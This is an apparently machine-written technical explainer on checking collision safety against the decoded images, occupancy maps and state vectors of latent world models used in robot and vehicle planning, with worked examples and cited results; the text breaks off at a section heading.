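# Checking safety on the decoded output of latent world models

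## What is a latent world model, and what does it mean to check its decoded output for safety?

A world model is a learned predictor of how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. A robot can use one to test a manoeuvre in software before carrying it out. Predicting every future camera image in full is slow, since even a small colour frame of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 numbers, most of them describing floor and wall. A latent world model instead predicts a compressed internal state, but people can't tell by looking at that state whether the robot is about to hit something. Engineers can decode the predicted state into a form with shapes and distances, then run an ordinary collision test on the result.

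The running example is a robot with a forward-facing camera that drives towards a box 3 m ahead and must stay at least 0.3 m away from it.

### From a camera frame to a rollout

The encoder is a neural network that turns a real observation, here the camera frame, into a latent state, a vector or grid of numbers that summarizes the situation for the model. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) compresses each frame into a single vector of 192 numbers. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead keeps a grid with one vector for each patch of the image. It uses DINOv2 as its encoder, a network that other researchers had already trained on many images.

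No one assigns a meaning to the individual numbers in the latent state. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes this state as a learned statistic of what the agent has seen and done, which need not equal the physical state. The survey adds that two histories can look the same for predicting reward but differ in a variable that determines whether an action is safe. The robot's latent state might predict progress down the corridor well but be vague about where the near face of the box is.

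The dynamics model is a second network. It takes the current latent state and an action, and outputs a prediction of the next latent state. In the notation of Maes and colleagues,

$$\hat{z}_1 = \mathrm{enc}(o_1), \qquad \hat{z}_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(\hat{z}_t, a_t),$$

where $o_1$ is the current frame and $a_t$ the action at step $t$. Feeding each output back in with the next action gives a rollout, a sequence of latent states for a whole candidate sequence of actions. LeWorldModel's steps are coarse: each covers a block of five actions, and the planner looks five steps ahead, which makes 25 actions in all.

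Only the start of that chain comes from a real image. The encoder computes an encoded latent from an actual observation, whereas the dynamics model produces a predicted latent without an observation of that step. Training keeps the two close by encoding the next real frame and penalising the squared distance $\|\hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|^2$ between the prediction and the encoding. During planning, the next frame does not exist yet, so nothing corrects a rollout that drifts. Maes and colleagues acknowledge that prediction errors accumulate as the horizon grows.

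Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, call a model faithful if it meets two conditions. First, for every state and action, encoding the state and then predicting one step must give the same latent state as letting the real system take the step and then encoding the result. Second, different physical states must have different latent states. They tested LeWorldModel and two other well-known models on three simple simulated control tasks, and none was faithful by this definition. On CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, the predictions of the models that learned from pixels had diverged from the recorded trajectory within 30 control steps, or 0.6 seconds of simulated time. This is a single preprint on deliberately simple systems, but a model that loses track of one pole is unlikely to be reliable in a cluttered warehouse.

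### Decoders trained with the model, and decoders added afterwards

The decoder does the reverse, turning a latent state into an image, an occupancy map (a grid giving the probability that each cell of space is occupied) or a state vector of physical coordinates. What we can learn from its output depends heavily on where the decoder comes from.

One group of world models trains the decoder together with the rest of the model. In *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) built PlaNet, which learns its encoder, dynamics model and decoder together. Part of its training loss measures how well the decoder reconstructs the real image from the latent state. DreamerV3, the system in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), also trains its decoder as part of the model's loss. *MuDreamer* (2024) explains that this loss pushes the model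 to keep everything the decoder needs to reconstruct the observation in its hidden state. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) keeps most of DreamerV3 but removes the decoder, so only the Dreamer models trained with reconstruction belong in this group.

DINO-WM and LeWorldModel learn to predict latent states without reconstructing images. To view the predictions as images, researchers train a separate decoder post hoc, which the world model never uses. Zhou and colleagues call the DINO-WM decoder "entirely optional" and train it by minimising $\|q(z_t) - o_t\|^2$, where $q$ is the decoder and $z_t$ is the encoding of the real frame $o_t$. The decoder is therefore trained only on encoded latents, and it first receives predicted latents when it is used to decode a rollout.

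Training the dynamics model on the decoder's loss can hurt planning. When Zhou and colleagues let that loss flow back into the dynamics model, success on a task of pushing a T-shaped block fell from 0.92 to 0.80. That is only one task, but it shows why a designer who cares about planning might choose not to train the latent state to be easier to decode. Maes and colleagues use their decoder "only as a diagnostic tool", and report that the decoded rollouts of a robot arm keep the layout of the scene but lose finer detail such as the angle of the gripper. Losing the angle is harmless in an illustration, but less so if a clearance test depends on it. Decoded images can also have more serious errors, such as missing obstacles.

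PlaNet trains its decoder jointly, but its planner does not use the decoder to choose actions. Hafner and colleagues describe the decoder as a source of training signal. Dreamer's policy likewise learns from sequences of predicted latents without decoding them into images. Joint training encourages latent states that can be decoded, but it does not make the planner use the decoded images.

### How a planner uses the model

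Planning with DINO-WM or LeWorldModel starts from two images, the current view and a picture of the goal. The encoder turns both into latent states. The planner then samples many candidate action sequences, rolls each one out in latent space, and scores it by how far its last predicted latent lies from the goal's encoded latent:

$$C = \|\hat{z}_H - z_g\|^2.$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps in the plan and $z_g$ is the encoded goal. The planner chooses the sequence with the lowest cost. PlaNet works the same way, except that it adds up predicted rewards and uses no goal image.

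These systems can't try every action sequence, so they use sampling planners. The most common is the cross-entropy method, which draws a batch of action sequences from a Gaussian distribution, keeps the few with the lowest cost and refits the Gaussian to them. After a set number of rounds, it returns the mean of the final distribution as the plan. With the settings of Maes and colleagues, each round draws 300 sequences and keeps 30, and the block-pushing task gets up to 30 rounds, or 9,000 rollouts for one plan. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) is a similar method that averages the samples, giving more weight to the lower-cost ones. The robot executes some or all of the plan, takes a new picture and plans again.

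Suppose the goal image shows the robot parked close to the box. The cost has no term for collisions or the 0.3 m clearance, so it penalizes a plan that clips the box only if the collision happens to move the last predicted latent away from the goal. The clearance rule has to be specified separately.

### Predicate, margin and the check itself

A safety predicate is a yes-or-no condition on a state. Mao, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot Safety Prediction for Autonomous Robots with Foundation World Models*, write it as $\varphi(x_t)$, where $x_t$ is the physical state at time $t$. They define safety over a horizon as the predicate holding at every moment in it.

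A margin is a number that tells how far a state is from violating the predicate. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, follow the usual convention in control theory, in which the margin is negative exactly where the system has failed. Their textbook case is a vehicle at position $(p^x, p^y)$ that must avoid a round obstacle of radius 0.5 m at the origin, with margin $(p^x)^2 + (p^y)^2 - 0.5^2$. The sign is always right, but the value is not a distance: a vehicle 1 m from the centre has 0.5 m of clearance and the formula gives 0.75. For a yes-or-no verdict that is fine. Anyone who wants to know how close the call was should use metres, and for the robot and the box the natural margin is

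$$m = d - 0.3,$$

where $d$ is the distance in metres from the front of the robot to the near face of the box.

For each candidate plan, the planner decodes every predicted latent in the rollout, applies the predicate to each decoded output, and rejects the plan if any output fails. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 m and the decoded distances along a five-step plan are 2.4, 1.8, 1.2, 0.7 and 0.4 m. The smallest margin is 0.1 m, so the plan passes. A plan that ends at 0.2 m has a margin of −0.1 m, and the planner discards it even if its final latent is closer to the goal. The most worrying error is a missed hazard, in which an unsafe future passes the check. Mao and colleagues count these as false positives and track their rate separately for that reason.

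*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) adds a safety check to a frozen LeWorldModel for parking cars and tractor-trailers. One small network decodes the vehicle's future motion from the predicted latents, and another decodes a map of the unsafe area from the current camera image once per planning cycle. Hand-written constraint functions, which must all be zero or more, then test for collisions, leaving the workspace and jackknifing. The planner checks both the sampled candidates and the final plan, because an average of safe plans can be unsafe. If one plan passes a box on the left and another passes it on the right, their average drives into it. In simulated tractor-trailer parking, the share of unsafe runs fell from 34.4% to none with the shield. The shield also adds a calibrated error margin to each predicted position and keeps a stopping manoeuvre in reserve, so this preprint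 result can't be credited to the check alone.

Mao and colleagues observe that standard latent states have no physical meaning, so nobody can evaluate a predicate on them directly, and the usual solution is to train another network to judge safety. Nakamura and colleagues, for example, train a failure classifier on observations labelled safe and unsafe. In their vehicle simulation, the labels came from the true state, but on a real robot somebody has to find or stage the failures. The hand-written rule $d \geq 0.3$ needs no recorded crashes, and a safety engineer who has never trained a network can read and challenge it. If the warehouse decides that the limit should be 0.5 m, someone changes one number and no model needs retraining.

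Checking decoded output still requires some labels. Kim and colleagues needed recorded vehicle positions and masks of the unsafe area to train their two networks. A decoder that outputs plain images avoids this, but other software then has to find the box in the image. People also have to be able to write down the safety rule. Nakamura and colleagues chose a classifier partly because their robot had to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling it, and there is no simple formula for "spilling" in terms of coordinates.

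### Three claims that a passed check might support

If the plan that ends 0.4 m from the box passes the check, the narrowest claim is that the decoded output is safe, meaning that the clearance never drops below 0.3 m in the images, maps or coordinates the decoder produced. The check tests this claim directly, so a pass establishes it unless there is a bug in the rule or in the software that measures the distance.

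A stronger claim is that the latent rollout the planner used is safe. A list of 192 numbers is neither safe nor unsafe by itself, so the claim means that the situation the predicted latents represent, which the planner scored, contains no violation. If the latent state places the robot 0.2 m from the box but the decoder draws the gap as 0.4 m, the decoded output is safe and the latent rollout is not. A post-hoc decoder is especially suspect here, since the planner would have chosen the same plan without it.

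The people in the warehouse care about whether what actually happens will be safe. Predicting that also requires a dynamics model that is right about what the actions do. For example, the latent state and the decoder may both give a distance of 0.4 m from the box, but the floor is wet and the robot slides to within 0.1 m of it.

Planners make this kind of gap more likely because they search for plans that the model rates highly, and those ratings can be wrong. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, ran the cross-entropy method on DINO-WM in a task that required steering through a door in a wall, and executed the plan after every round of the search. Success peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds and fell to 0.39 after 30, while the model rated the plans better and better. On all 61 problems where they could compare a plan that worked with a later one that failed, the model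 rated the failed plan higher. Most of these plans failed because they didn't reach the goal, and the preprint did not count collisions, but a search that exploits the model's errors about reaching the goal can also exploit its errors about clearance from obstacles.

Researchers who build such systems tend to be frank about the limits of their safety claims. Nakamura and colleagues limit their assurance to the robot's own "representation of the world", and Kim and colleagues write that a favourable predicted safety value does not by itself establish that the robot meets its physical constraints. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), another recent preprint, states, "Safety is enforced in the learned model and not in the environment." In its tests, 20% to 25% of the episodes still ended in a violation. Most of those violations followed a plan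 that the model had flagged as unsafe, and the system had no fallback to switch to, so the figure is less damning for the model than it looks. In the remaining violations, as with the wet floor, the model's check found no problem but the real run broke the rule.

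## How is a hand-written safety check applied to decoded images, maps and state vectors?

The clearance rule for the warehouse robot needs a distance in metres. Some decoders output that distance directly, as one number in a state vector. Others output a grid of occupancy probabilities or a picture, and other software must then locate the box. Each extra program adds its own errors, so the result of a check on a picture depends on those programs as well as on the world model.

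### Images

Suppose the camera sits at the very front of the robot, 0.2 m above a flat floor, and looks straight ahead with a focal length of 200 pixels (the focal length fixes how large an object appears at a given distance). An object detector, a network that finds objects in an image and outlines each one, processes a decoded frame and locates the lower edge of the box. If that edge lies $y$ pixels below the horizon, similar triangles give

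$$d = \frac{200 \times 0.2}{y} = \frac{40}{y}.$$

In the last frame of the plan that ends 0.4 m from the box, the edge lies 100 pixels below the horizon. The margin is 0.1 m, so the plan passes.

The distance estimate is more accurate when the box is close, which is where precision matters. At 2.4 m the box's lower edge is only about 17 pixels below the horizon, and an error of one pixel shifts the estimate by roughly 0.15 m. At 0.4 m the same error shifts it by less than half a centimetre. But a frame 224 pixels high with the horizon halfway up has only 112 rows below the horizon, so the edge leaves the picture once the box is closer than about 0.36 m. A frame that breaks the 0.3 m rule therefore has no lower edge to measure, and the programmer has to decide that a missing edge counts as a failure. Frames in which the detector finds no box need a similar decision, because code that loops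 over an empty list of obstacles will pass the frame.

Wang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Driving into the Future*, ran a check of this kind on generated video for a car with six cameras. Their video diffusion model, Drive-WM, starts from random noise in a latent space and removes it in 50 passes, guided by recent camera frames and the car's planned motion. A decoder then produces frames of 384 by 192 pixels for each camera. Unlike LeWorldModel's pictures, these frames affect the plan, because the system scores them.

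An existing driving planner called VAD proposes a trajectory for each of three commands: go straight, turn left and turn right. Drive-WM generates the video that the cameras would record along each trajectory. A 3D object detector then finds the other road users in the video, and an online map predictor, a network that draws the road layout from camera images, finds the curbs and lane lines. From that geometry, hand-written formulas compute two scores:

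- The object reward depends on the distance to other road users, both ahead and to the side.
- The map reward depends on the distance from the curb and on how well the car keeps to the centre line.

The total reward is the product of the object reward and the map reward, so a good score on one can't easily make up for a bad score on the other. A plan with an object reward of 0.1 and a map reward of 0.9 gets 0.09, while a plan with 0.5 on both gets 0.25, although the two have the same sum. The system picks the trajectory with the highest product, extends it and repeats, building a tree of plans. Wang and colleagues describe no threshold below which the car rejects all three options, so if every trajectory ends in a crash, the system still picks the one with the highest reward.

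They tested the planner on nuScenes, a public set of recorded city drives. The test is open-loop, so no car drives the planned path. The evaluators lay the path over the recording and count how often the car would overlap another road user. The average collision rate was 0.93% when VAD received a random command, 0.26% when Drive-WM chose among the three commands, and 0.22% when VAD received the command that matched the recorded drive. The check therefore recovered most of the loss caused by random commands but didn't beat VAD with the matching command. Some of the gain may have little to do with avoiding other cars, since a random command often sends the car into a turn that the road doesn't have. The two rewards also overlapped a good deal. One alone lowered the rate to 0.39% and the other to 0.27%, so their product was barely better than the stronger of the two.

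The detector is the least reliable step in this process. Wang and colleagues ran a 3D detector on real and generated frames and measured its mean average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses objects or reports ones that aren't there. It scored 37.78 on the real frames and 20.66 on the generated ones. The map predictor scored 59.30 and 37.68. In that test, the video model received the true position of every object in every frame and only had to draw the objects. When it generates video for a planner, it also has to predict where the other cars will go.

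With several cameras, the decoded images must also agree with each other. If a van straddles two neighbouring views and the model draws it in slightly different places, the detector gets two incompatible positions for it. The first version of Drive-WM generated all six views jointly, and its neighbouring views had only 45.8% as many matching points as real images. Generating three views first and then filling in the ones between them raised this to 94.4%.

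A detector and a map predictor also limit the check to hazards they were trained to find. Wang and colleagues say that damaged road surfaces and water from a sprinkler are hard to turn into boxes and lines. They gave the generated video to GPT-4V, a general model that accepts images and text, and it rated steering around a puddle above driving through it at speed. They offer this as an example and don't measure how often such ratings are right.

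### Asking a language model whether the frames show a collision

Zhou and Negrut (2025), in *ChronoDreamer*, go further and rely on a model of this type for the whole safety judgement. Their world model models a simulated robot arm with a camera mounted on it, working above a table of objects such as bottles, flashlights and flexible beams. From recent frames and a candidate action, it predicts the next frames, the joint angles and a contact map. The contact map is an image aligned with the camera that shows each contact as a coloured blob, with red encoding the strength of the force and green and blue encoding its direction. A physics simulator supplies the true contact forces for training.

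Gemma 3, an open Google model that takes images as well as text, then receives the recent frames, the predicted frames and the predicted contact map, and outputs whether a collision is likely. The safety predicate consists of English instructions, which tell the model to report a collision only if the predicted frames show physically plausible contact and a visible effect, where either the object moves or bends, or the gripper keeps pressing on it. The contact map alone is not enough, because Zhou and Negrut warn in the prompt that it is noisy and often has false positives. If the model reports a likely collision, the planner samples another action. After three rejected attempts, it stops sampling and moves the arm upwards, away from the table.

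The December 2025 version of the preprint gives no measured accuracy for this judge. Zhou and Negrut inspected examples and report that the system recognises possible collisions in most cases. They work through one example. In the first attempt, the gripper pushes an object across the table, and Gemma reports a collision with a confidence of 0.95. In the second, the arm lifts away, and Gemma reports no collision, with a confidence of 0.3. This shows that the loop runs, but not how many collisions the judge misses. The candidate actions were random movements, so the judge's performance with a goal-directed planner is unknown.

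The judge must answer that there is no collision if the evidence is ambiguous or blurred, which looks like a mistake for a safety check. Zhou and Negrut note that their predicted frames tend to become blurry after contact, so blur is a sign of contact in this system, yet the rule makes the judge report no collision. The rule is meant to reduce false alarms, which is reasonable when a false alarm leads to a few seconds of replanning, but it makes missed hazards more likely.

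The question in the prompt doesn't suit the warehouse robot either, because it is about contact and the rule requires 0.3 m of clearance. Plans that end 0.4 m and 0.2 m from the box both avoid touching it, so a correct judge would pass both, even though the second breaks the rule. The question would have to be about distance, and estimating distance from a single camera's image requires the same calibration as the geometric method.

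### Occupancy maps

An occupancy map already describes space, so the check needs no detector. The software marks the cells that the robot would cover at each step of the plan, its footprint, and looks at the probabilities in those cells. If $F_t$ is the set of covered cells at step $t$ and $O_t(c)$ is the decoded probability that cell $c$ is occupied, the two obvious scores are

$$s_{\max} = \max_{c \in F_t} O_t(c), \qquad s_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{c \in F_t} O_t(c).$$

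For a robot 0.6 m square and cells of 0.1 m, the software applies the clearance rule by widening the footprint three cells on every side, to 12 by 12, or 144 cells. If the plan ends 0.4 m from the box, the widened footprint stops one row short of it, every covered cell has a probability near zero, and the plan passes. If the plan ends 0.2 m away, the box fills six of the widened footprint's cells. If the decoder gives those cells a probability of 0.9, either score will catch the overlap.

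The maximum and the sum can lead to different decisions when the decoder is unsure. Suppose the six cells hold 0.3 each and the empty floor holds 0.01 per cell. The maximum is 0.3, so a threshold of 0.5 allows the plan. The sum is about 3.2, against 1.4 for an empty footprint, so a threshold of 2 rejects it. Summing picks up faint evidence spread over several cells, but its threshold depends on the size of the robot, since a footprint of 300 cells would exceed 2 even on an empty floor.

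Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) built a planner around this idea in *Driving in the Occupancy World*, using the same nuScenes recordings. Their system, Drive-OccWorld, encodes the camera images into its latent state, a grid of vectors that represents the street from above. The part they call the "world decoder" is the dynamics model. Small output layers decode each predicted grid into a 3D occupancy map and an estimate of how the occupied cells are moving. These layers are trained with the rest of the system on labelled occupancy.

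A sampler proposes many trajectories, and the planner adds up three costs for each:

- The agent cost penalises a trajectory that overlaps cells occupied by other road users, or that passes too close to them.
- The road cost penalises leaving the drivable area, which the planner also extracts from the decoded occupancy.
- The volume cost comes from a learned layer that turns the latent grid into a 2D map of costs, so it doesn't use the decoded occupancy.

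The planner selects the trajectory with the lowest total cost. A further network then refines this trajectory using the latent grid and outputs the final one. Yang and colleagues do not describe applying the costs again to the result, so the footprint test may have approved a different trajectory from the one the car would drive. The training loss does, however, penalise final trajectories that run into occupied cells.

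They removed one part at a time to measure what each contributes. The rates below are open-loop collision rates, averaged over horizons of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 seconds.

| Part removed | Average collision rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.09% |
| Road cost | 0.11% |
| Volume cost | 0.14% |
| Refinement step | 0.20% |

Removing the agent cost also raised the collision rate, which Yang and colleagues highlight in their discussion. But removing either of the learned parts that use the latent grid did more harm than removing the hand-written road cost. The full system's low collision rate comes from both the explicit check and the learned components, so it isn't evidence for the check alone.

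Cell size limits how precisely a footprint test can enforce a distance. Drive-OccWorld's output layers produce a grid of 200 by 200 by 16 cells for a space 102.4 m square and 8 m high, so each cell is about half a metre across. That is acceptable for a car keeping away from other cars, but too coarse for the warehouse robot, because a box 0.2 m ahead and a box 0.4 m ahead may fall in the same cell.

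Collision rates from different papers also need care, because they may be calculated differently. On the full three-second test, Yang and colleagues report 0.29% for Drive-OccWorld when the rate at each horizon is taken by itself, and 0.11% when earlier, easier moments are averaged in. Drive-WM's 0.26% is also an average, so the fair comparison is 0.26% against 0.11%. The two systems differ in much more than the kind of output they decode, so this gap doesn't show that maps are better than pictures for checking.

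### Checking only for new danger

*RiskWorld* (Zeng, Cai and colleagues, preprint, September 2026) uses the footprint test more sparingly. Most threats to a car are already visible in the current scene, and the planner first picks a trajectory from that scene alone. It then uses the occupancy forecast only to find dangers that haven't appeared yet, such as a van about to pull into the lane.

For each of 12 candidate trajectories and each half-second step, the software takes the maximum occupancy under the footprint in the forecast, $\rho^F$. It takes the same maximum in a copy of the current scene in which nothing moves, $\rho^C$. The correction to the collision score is

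$$b = \beta\,\gamma \tanh\!\left(\frac{\|\delta E\|}{\sqrt{n}}\right)\max(\rho^F - \rho^C,\, 0).$$

Here $\delta E$ is the difference between two lists of $n$ features that a network extracts around the car's planned position, one from the forecast and one from the frozen scene. Another trained network outputs the gain $\gamma$, which is never negative, and $\beta$ is a constant. The collision probability becomes $\sigma(c + b)$, where $c$ is the score from the current scene and $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1.

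If the van is already parked in the way, $\rho^F$ and $\rho^C$ are about equal, so the correction is close to zero and the current-scene score must account for the van. If the van will pull out, $\rho^C$ might be 0.1 and $\rho^F$ 0.7, and the correction raises the score. The correction never lowers the score, so the forecast cannot make a trajectory look safer than it does now. This is a sensible precaution against a world model that forgets obstacles.

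When the check raises a trajectory's risk score, the planner switches to another candidate only if the added risk is large enough and the other candidate is no worse on any risk measure, better on at least one, and not predicted to stray much further from how a human would drive. If no candidate qualifies, the car keeps the flagged trajectory. Zeng and colleagues state that these constraints "do not guarantee collision avoidance".

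In the preprint's open-loop test, adding the forecast to the current-scene check lowered the average collision rate from 0.12% to 0.09%, and the rate at the three-second horizon from 0.17% to 0.14%. The test has 5,119 usable samples with six steps each, or about 30,700 steps, so the drop in the average rate amounts to about nine colliding steps. Neighbouring samples from one recorded drive overlap heavily, so those nine could come from a handful of scenes. An improvement is plausible, but the evidence is thin and comes from one preprint.

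Besides camera features, RiskWorld receives the positions and past movements of other road users from the dataset's human annotations, along with a street map. A real car would have to estimate this information with its own detectors, and the test leaves out their errors. When Zeng and colleagues blanked out the features built from the annotations and map, the collision rate rose to 0.28%.

RiskWorld can check many candidate plans quickly because it computes one forecast and tests every candidate against it. Going from 1 candidate to 24 raised the total time, excluding the processing of the camera images, from 44.16 to 45.20 milliseconds. Drive-WM has to generate a new video for each plan. But with a shared forecast, other road users can't react to what the car does, so if the car brakes, the driver behind it won't brake in response. Zeng and colleagues also keep the footprint aligned with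 the car's present heading, so when a plan turns sharply, the corners of the real car may stick out of the shape that the software tests.

### State vectors

With a state vector the check is ordinary geometry. The usual tool is the signed distance, which is the distance in metres from a point to the surface of an obstacle, positive outside the obstacle and negative inside it. For a rectangular box with centre $c$ and half-widths $h$, seen from above, the signed distance from a point $p$ is

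$$q = |p - c| - h, \qquad s(p) = \|\max(q, 0)\| + \min(\max(q_x, q_y),\, 0),$$

where the absolute value and the first maximum apply to each coordinate separately. Outside the box only the first term counts, and inside it only the second.

In this example, the robot is a disc of radius 0.3 m whose front starts at $x = 0$. The box is 0.6 m square with its near face at $x = 3$, so its centre is at (3.3, 0) and its half-widths are 0.3 m. At the end of the plan, the decoder puts the robot's centre at (2.3, 0), which gives $q = (0.7, -0.3)$ and a signed distance of 0.7 m. Subtracting the robot's radius leaves 0.4 m of clearance, and subtracting the required 0.3 m leaves a margin of 0.1 m. If the robot had drifted 0.8 m to one side, the nearest point would be a corner of the box, and the same formula would give a margin of about 0.26 m.

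This test takes the least computation and is the easiest to audit, but it depends on the decoder's accuracy. If the decoder places the robot 0.15 m too far back, the software computes a margin of 0.1 m when the robot is really 0.05 m over the limit. A person might notice a smeared picture but couldn't spot this error by looking at a pair of coordinates. The calibrated error margin in Kim and colleagues' parking shield guards against errors of this kind. If the numbers in the latent state already had physical meaning, the formula would apply to them directly, without a decoder.

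For a robot arm, the state vector usually holds joint angles. The software first uses forward kinematics to compute the position of each part of the arm from the angles and the link lengths. It can then cover the arm with spheres, take the signed distance from each sphere's centre to each obstacle, subtract the radius and keep the smallest result. An error in a joint angle causes larger position errors farther along the arm. With a straight reach of 0.9 m, an error of 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) at the shoulder moves the hand by 4.5 cm and the elbow by about half of that. A decoder with a small average angle error can therefore still produce a large error in the position of the fingertips.

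*Leveraging Scene Embeddings for Gradient-Based Motion Planning in Latent Space* (Yamada, Hung and colleagues, 2023) decodes joint angles in this way for an arm with seven joints. Its planner, AMP-LS, has no dynamics model, so it isn't a world model in the full sense. An encoder compresses each pose of the arm from 16 numbers (the joint angles plus the position and orientation of the hand) into a latent state of 7, and a decoder reverses this. A path is a sequence of these latent states. The planner starts from the current pose and repeatedly adjusts the latent state to move the decoded hand towards the target while keeping the predicted risk of collision low.

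Each new state goes through an explicit check:

1. The decoder turns the latent state into joint angles.
2. A collision predictor estimates the probability that the arm hits something, and the planner rejects the pose if this isn't below 0.4.
3. The planner fills in the poses between the last accepted one and the new one, and the predictor tests those as well.
4. If one of the in-between poses collides, the planner goes back and puts less weight on reaching the target. The earlier the collision comes on the way, the more it reduces that weight.

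The collision predictor is a trained network and doesn't compute a signed distance. Its inputs are the latent state, a cloud of 3D points from a depth camera, and the position of each arm link relative to the nearest occupied region of that cloud. Yamada and colleagues trained it on scenes generated from a library of 8,828 object shapes, using a standard geometric collision program to label 2,048 arm poses in each scene. The network replaces the exact test when the exact shapes of the obstacles aren't available. For example, a depth camera on one side of a table can't see the back of a mug. Conventional planners that relied on a map built from the visible points sometimes planned a path through the hidden part of an object.

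In 100 new simulated scenes, AMP-LS succeeded in 88% of cases, compared with 75% when Yamada and colleagues removed the explicit check and left only the nudging. With 100 scenes the uncertainty is 6 to 8 percentage points either way, so the benefit is probably real but its size is uncertain. They attribute the drop to collisions that the nudging alone failed to prevent, because a planner that trades off several goals will sometimes accept a little contact for a better reach, while a hard test does not allow that trade. Removing the collision term from the nudging cut success to 46%, so the check works best as a backstop for a planner that already tries to avoid obstacles.

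### What the check needs besides the world model

None of these checks runs on the decoder's output alone. The table lists what an engineer would have to supply for the warehouse robot.

| Decoded output | Extra software | Data and measurements | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | An object detector, plus a map predictor if the robot must keep to lanes | Labelled images to train the detector; the camera's focal length, height and angle | Measured distance to the box is at least 0.3 m |
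| Occupancy map | A program that marks the footprint | Labels of occupied space to train the decoder; the robot's dimensions | Maximum or sum under the widened footprint stays below a threshold |
| State vector | A distance formula, plus forward kinematics for an arm | Recorded positions or joint angles to train the decoder; the shape and position of each obstacle | Signed distance, minus the robot's radius and 0.3 m, is at least zero |

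Every approach needs labels at some stage, and they are the expensive part. Even when the decoder outputs plain images, the object detector applied to them must be trained on images in which people have marked the objects. Drive-OccWorld's training labels for moving objects come from 3D boxes that annotators placed around vehicles and pedestrians. A simulator provides such labels for free, which is one reason so many of these systems appear in simulation first.

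The time between decoded steps matters as much as the geometry. RiskWorld and Drive-OccWorld test the footprint every half second, and at 10 to 20 metres per second a car covers 5 to 10 metres in that time. At the upper end, the gap between consecutive footprints is longer than most cars, and a cyclist could cross it without touching either footprint. The warehouse robot moves from 0.7 m to 0.4 m from the box in its last step, so the risk is smaller, but a person's leg could still pass through. AMP-LS tests the poses in between, and the same method works directly on a state vector. For an occupancy map, the software can mark every cell that the robot sweeps over between two steps and test that larger area against the maps at both ends. This stricter check will reject some plans that would have been fine.

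## Why do decoded images blur obstacles, drop them or invent them?

The checks described so far treat the decoded output as a description of the scene. A decoder can get that description wrong even when the latent state is right, and many of its errors follow from the loss that engineers use to train it. (Predicting the wrong events is a different failure, and it comes from the dynamics model.)

Encoding a real frame, decoding it immediately and comparing the picture with the original is a quick way to measure the errors that don't come from the dynamics model. *LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) reports this test for two decoders trained post hoc on frozen LeWorldModels. In TwoRooms, where an agent crosses a simple map through a doorway, the decoder's squared error was 324 times lower than that of always guessing the average frame. On the block-pushing task, it was only 3.7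 times lower on fresh frames, and the decoded pictures were visibly blurry. It was 7.1 times lower on frames held out from the same stored set as the training frames, so testing on frames that resemble the training data can make a decoder look better than it is.

Bansal and colleagues overstate the decoder's share of the difference by attributing all of it to the decoder, since no decoder can recover a block's angle if the encoder never stored it. The test also uses only encoded latents, and the decoder's errors may grow on the predicted latents of a rollout. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) describes a similar problem for safety classifiers that receive forecast images.

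### Blur comes from averaging

Training on squared error pushes a decoder towards the average of all the scenes that fit the latent state. Take a single cell of an occupancy map that, given the latent state, is occupied (value 1) with probability $p$ and empty (value 0) otherwise. If the decoder outputs $g$, its expected squared error is

$$p(1-g)^2 + (1-p)g^2 = (g-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The last term doesn't depend on $g$, so the error is smallest when $g = p$. Cross-entropy, another common loss for occupancy maps, is also smallest when $g = p$.

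The same argument applies to every pixel of an image. Blau and Michaeli (2017) explain in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that the image with the lowest expected squared error is an average over every image that could have produced the data, and that an average of valid images is often not a valid image. They showed this by adding noise to pure black-and-white pictures of handwritten digits. The restored pictures with the lowest squared error were blurry.

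In an occupancy map the average is a correct probability, but a simple check based on it can miss a collision. Suppose a trolley will stop in one of three neighbouring cells in front of the robot, each equally likely. The decoder outputs 1/3 for each cell. A check that compares the highest probability under the footprint with a threshold of 0.5 marks all three cells as free, even though a robot whose footprint covers all three is certain to hit the trolley.

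The three probabilities add up to 1, which is the true risk here. In general, the sum is an upper limit on the chance of touching anything, and the largest single probability is a lower limit. The map alone doesn't show where the risk falls between them. A longer trolley that fills all three cells at once, but appears only one time in three, would produce the same map with a risk of 1/3. A cautious programmer would therefore use the sum, but that works only if the decoder gives empty floor a very low probability of being occupied. To keep the sum over the robot's 144 cells below 0.05, the cells must average below 0.00035. The 0.01 per empty cell in the earlier example would block every plan.

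Averaging affects decoded state vectors too. Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.3 m from a box, and a plan will leave it either 0.2 m or 0.6 m away with equal probability. The decoder that minimises squared error outputs 0.4 m, so the plan passes with a margin of 0.1 m, although it breaks the rule half the time.

Outputting the single most likely picture avoids the smear but can drop an obstacle that is probably there. Blau and Michaeli mixed 5,400 blank images into 54,000 different digits and found that, as they added more noise, the most likely restoration was increasingly often a blank. The blanks are all identical, so their probabilities add up, while each digit picture is different and rare. The same could happen with a trolley in a warehouse corridor. If the corridor is empty with probability 40%, and the trolley stands in one of ten places with probability 6% each, the most likely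 picture shows an empty corridor, although there is a 60% chance of a trolley.

In decoded rollouts from the preprint *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026), a plain convolutional decoder on a frozen world model, LeWAM, consistently reproduces the position of a T-shaped block but blurs its rotation. The blur also appears in frames decoded from real observations, so the dynamics model isn't the cause. Averaging over several possible angles would produce this kind of blur, but a poorly trained decoder might too.

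### Small obstacles barely affect the score

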